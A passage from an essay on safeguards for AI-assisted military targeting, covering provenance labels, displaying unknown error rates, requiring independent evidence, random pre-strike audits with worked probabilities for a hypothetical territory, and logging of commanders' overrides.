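| Auditing samples of approved targets | Careless review; reliability that falls over time | Rare errors, and errors outside the sample |

Showing provenance is probably the easiest measure. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking* points out that tools for authenticating images change which checks are feasible. By the same reasoning, once a platform can display the age and source of every item, a commander can hardly claim that checking them is impracticable. But an authentic record may still be false. The label on the Minab school came from the official database, so its source would have looked reliable, and only its age would have given reason to doubt it.

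A label marking a claim as machine-made is most useful beside the claim itself in a target folder, because it can survive copying better there than a border around the page. But if nearly every item carries the label, officers may stop noticing it. They also need to know how often such items are wrong, and Wolf treats measuring this as the first precaution because later decisions depend on it. If nobody has measured the error rate in a particular district, or since the model was last retrained, the display should show "unknown" so that the commander can at least see that part of the verification is missing.

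When a model scores people, independent evidence would help the most, but requiring it would also remove many members from the list. The strict model in the invented territory flagged 24,000 members and 9,400 non-members. Suppose staff can find independent evidence against 60% of those members and, mistakenly, against 5% of the non-members. The list shrinks to 14,400 members and 470 non-members, and its precision rises from 72% to 97%. The army also loses 9,600 members from its list, and Wolf would weigh this kind of military loss against the lives saved.

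An audit could show whether the other safeguards work. Suppose auditors thoroughly investigate 50 of 1,000 approved targets, chosen at random, without seeing the model's scores. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If ten are wrong, the sample will include none about six times in ten. An audit of this size can expose a process that makes many errors, but it can't confirm that errors are very rare. It should take place before the attacks, to protect the people in the sample and because evidence is harder to find in rubble. The results would also help estimate the missing error rates.

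None of these measures would stop a commander from overriding a warning, as CNN's sources say some did before the war with Iran. The armed force could require her to record her name and her reason for the override, and have someone outside her chain of command review the entry before the attack.
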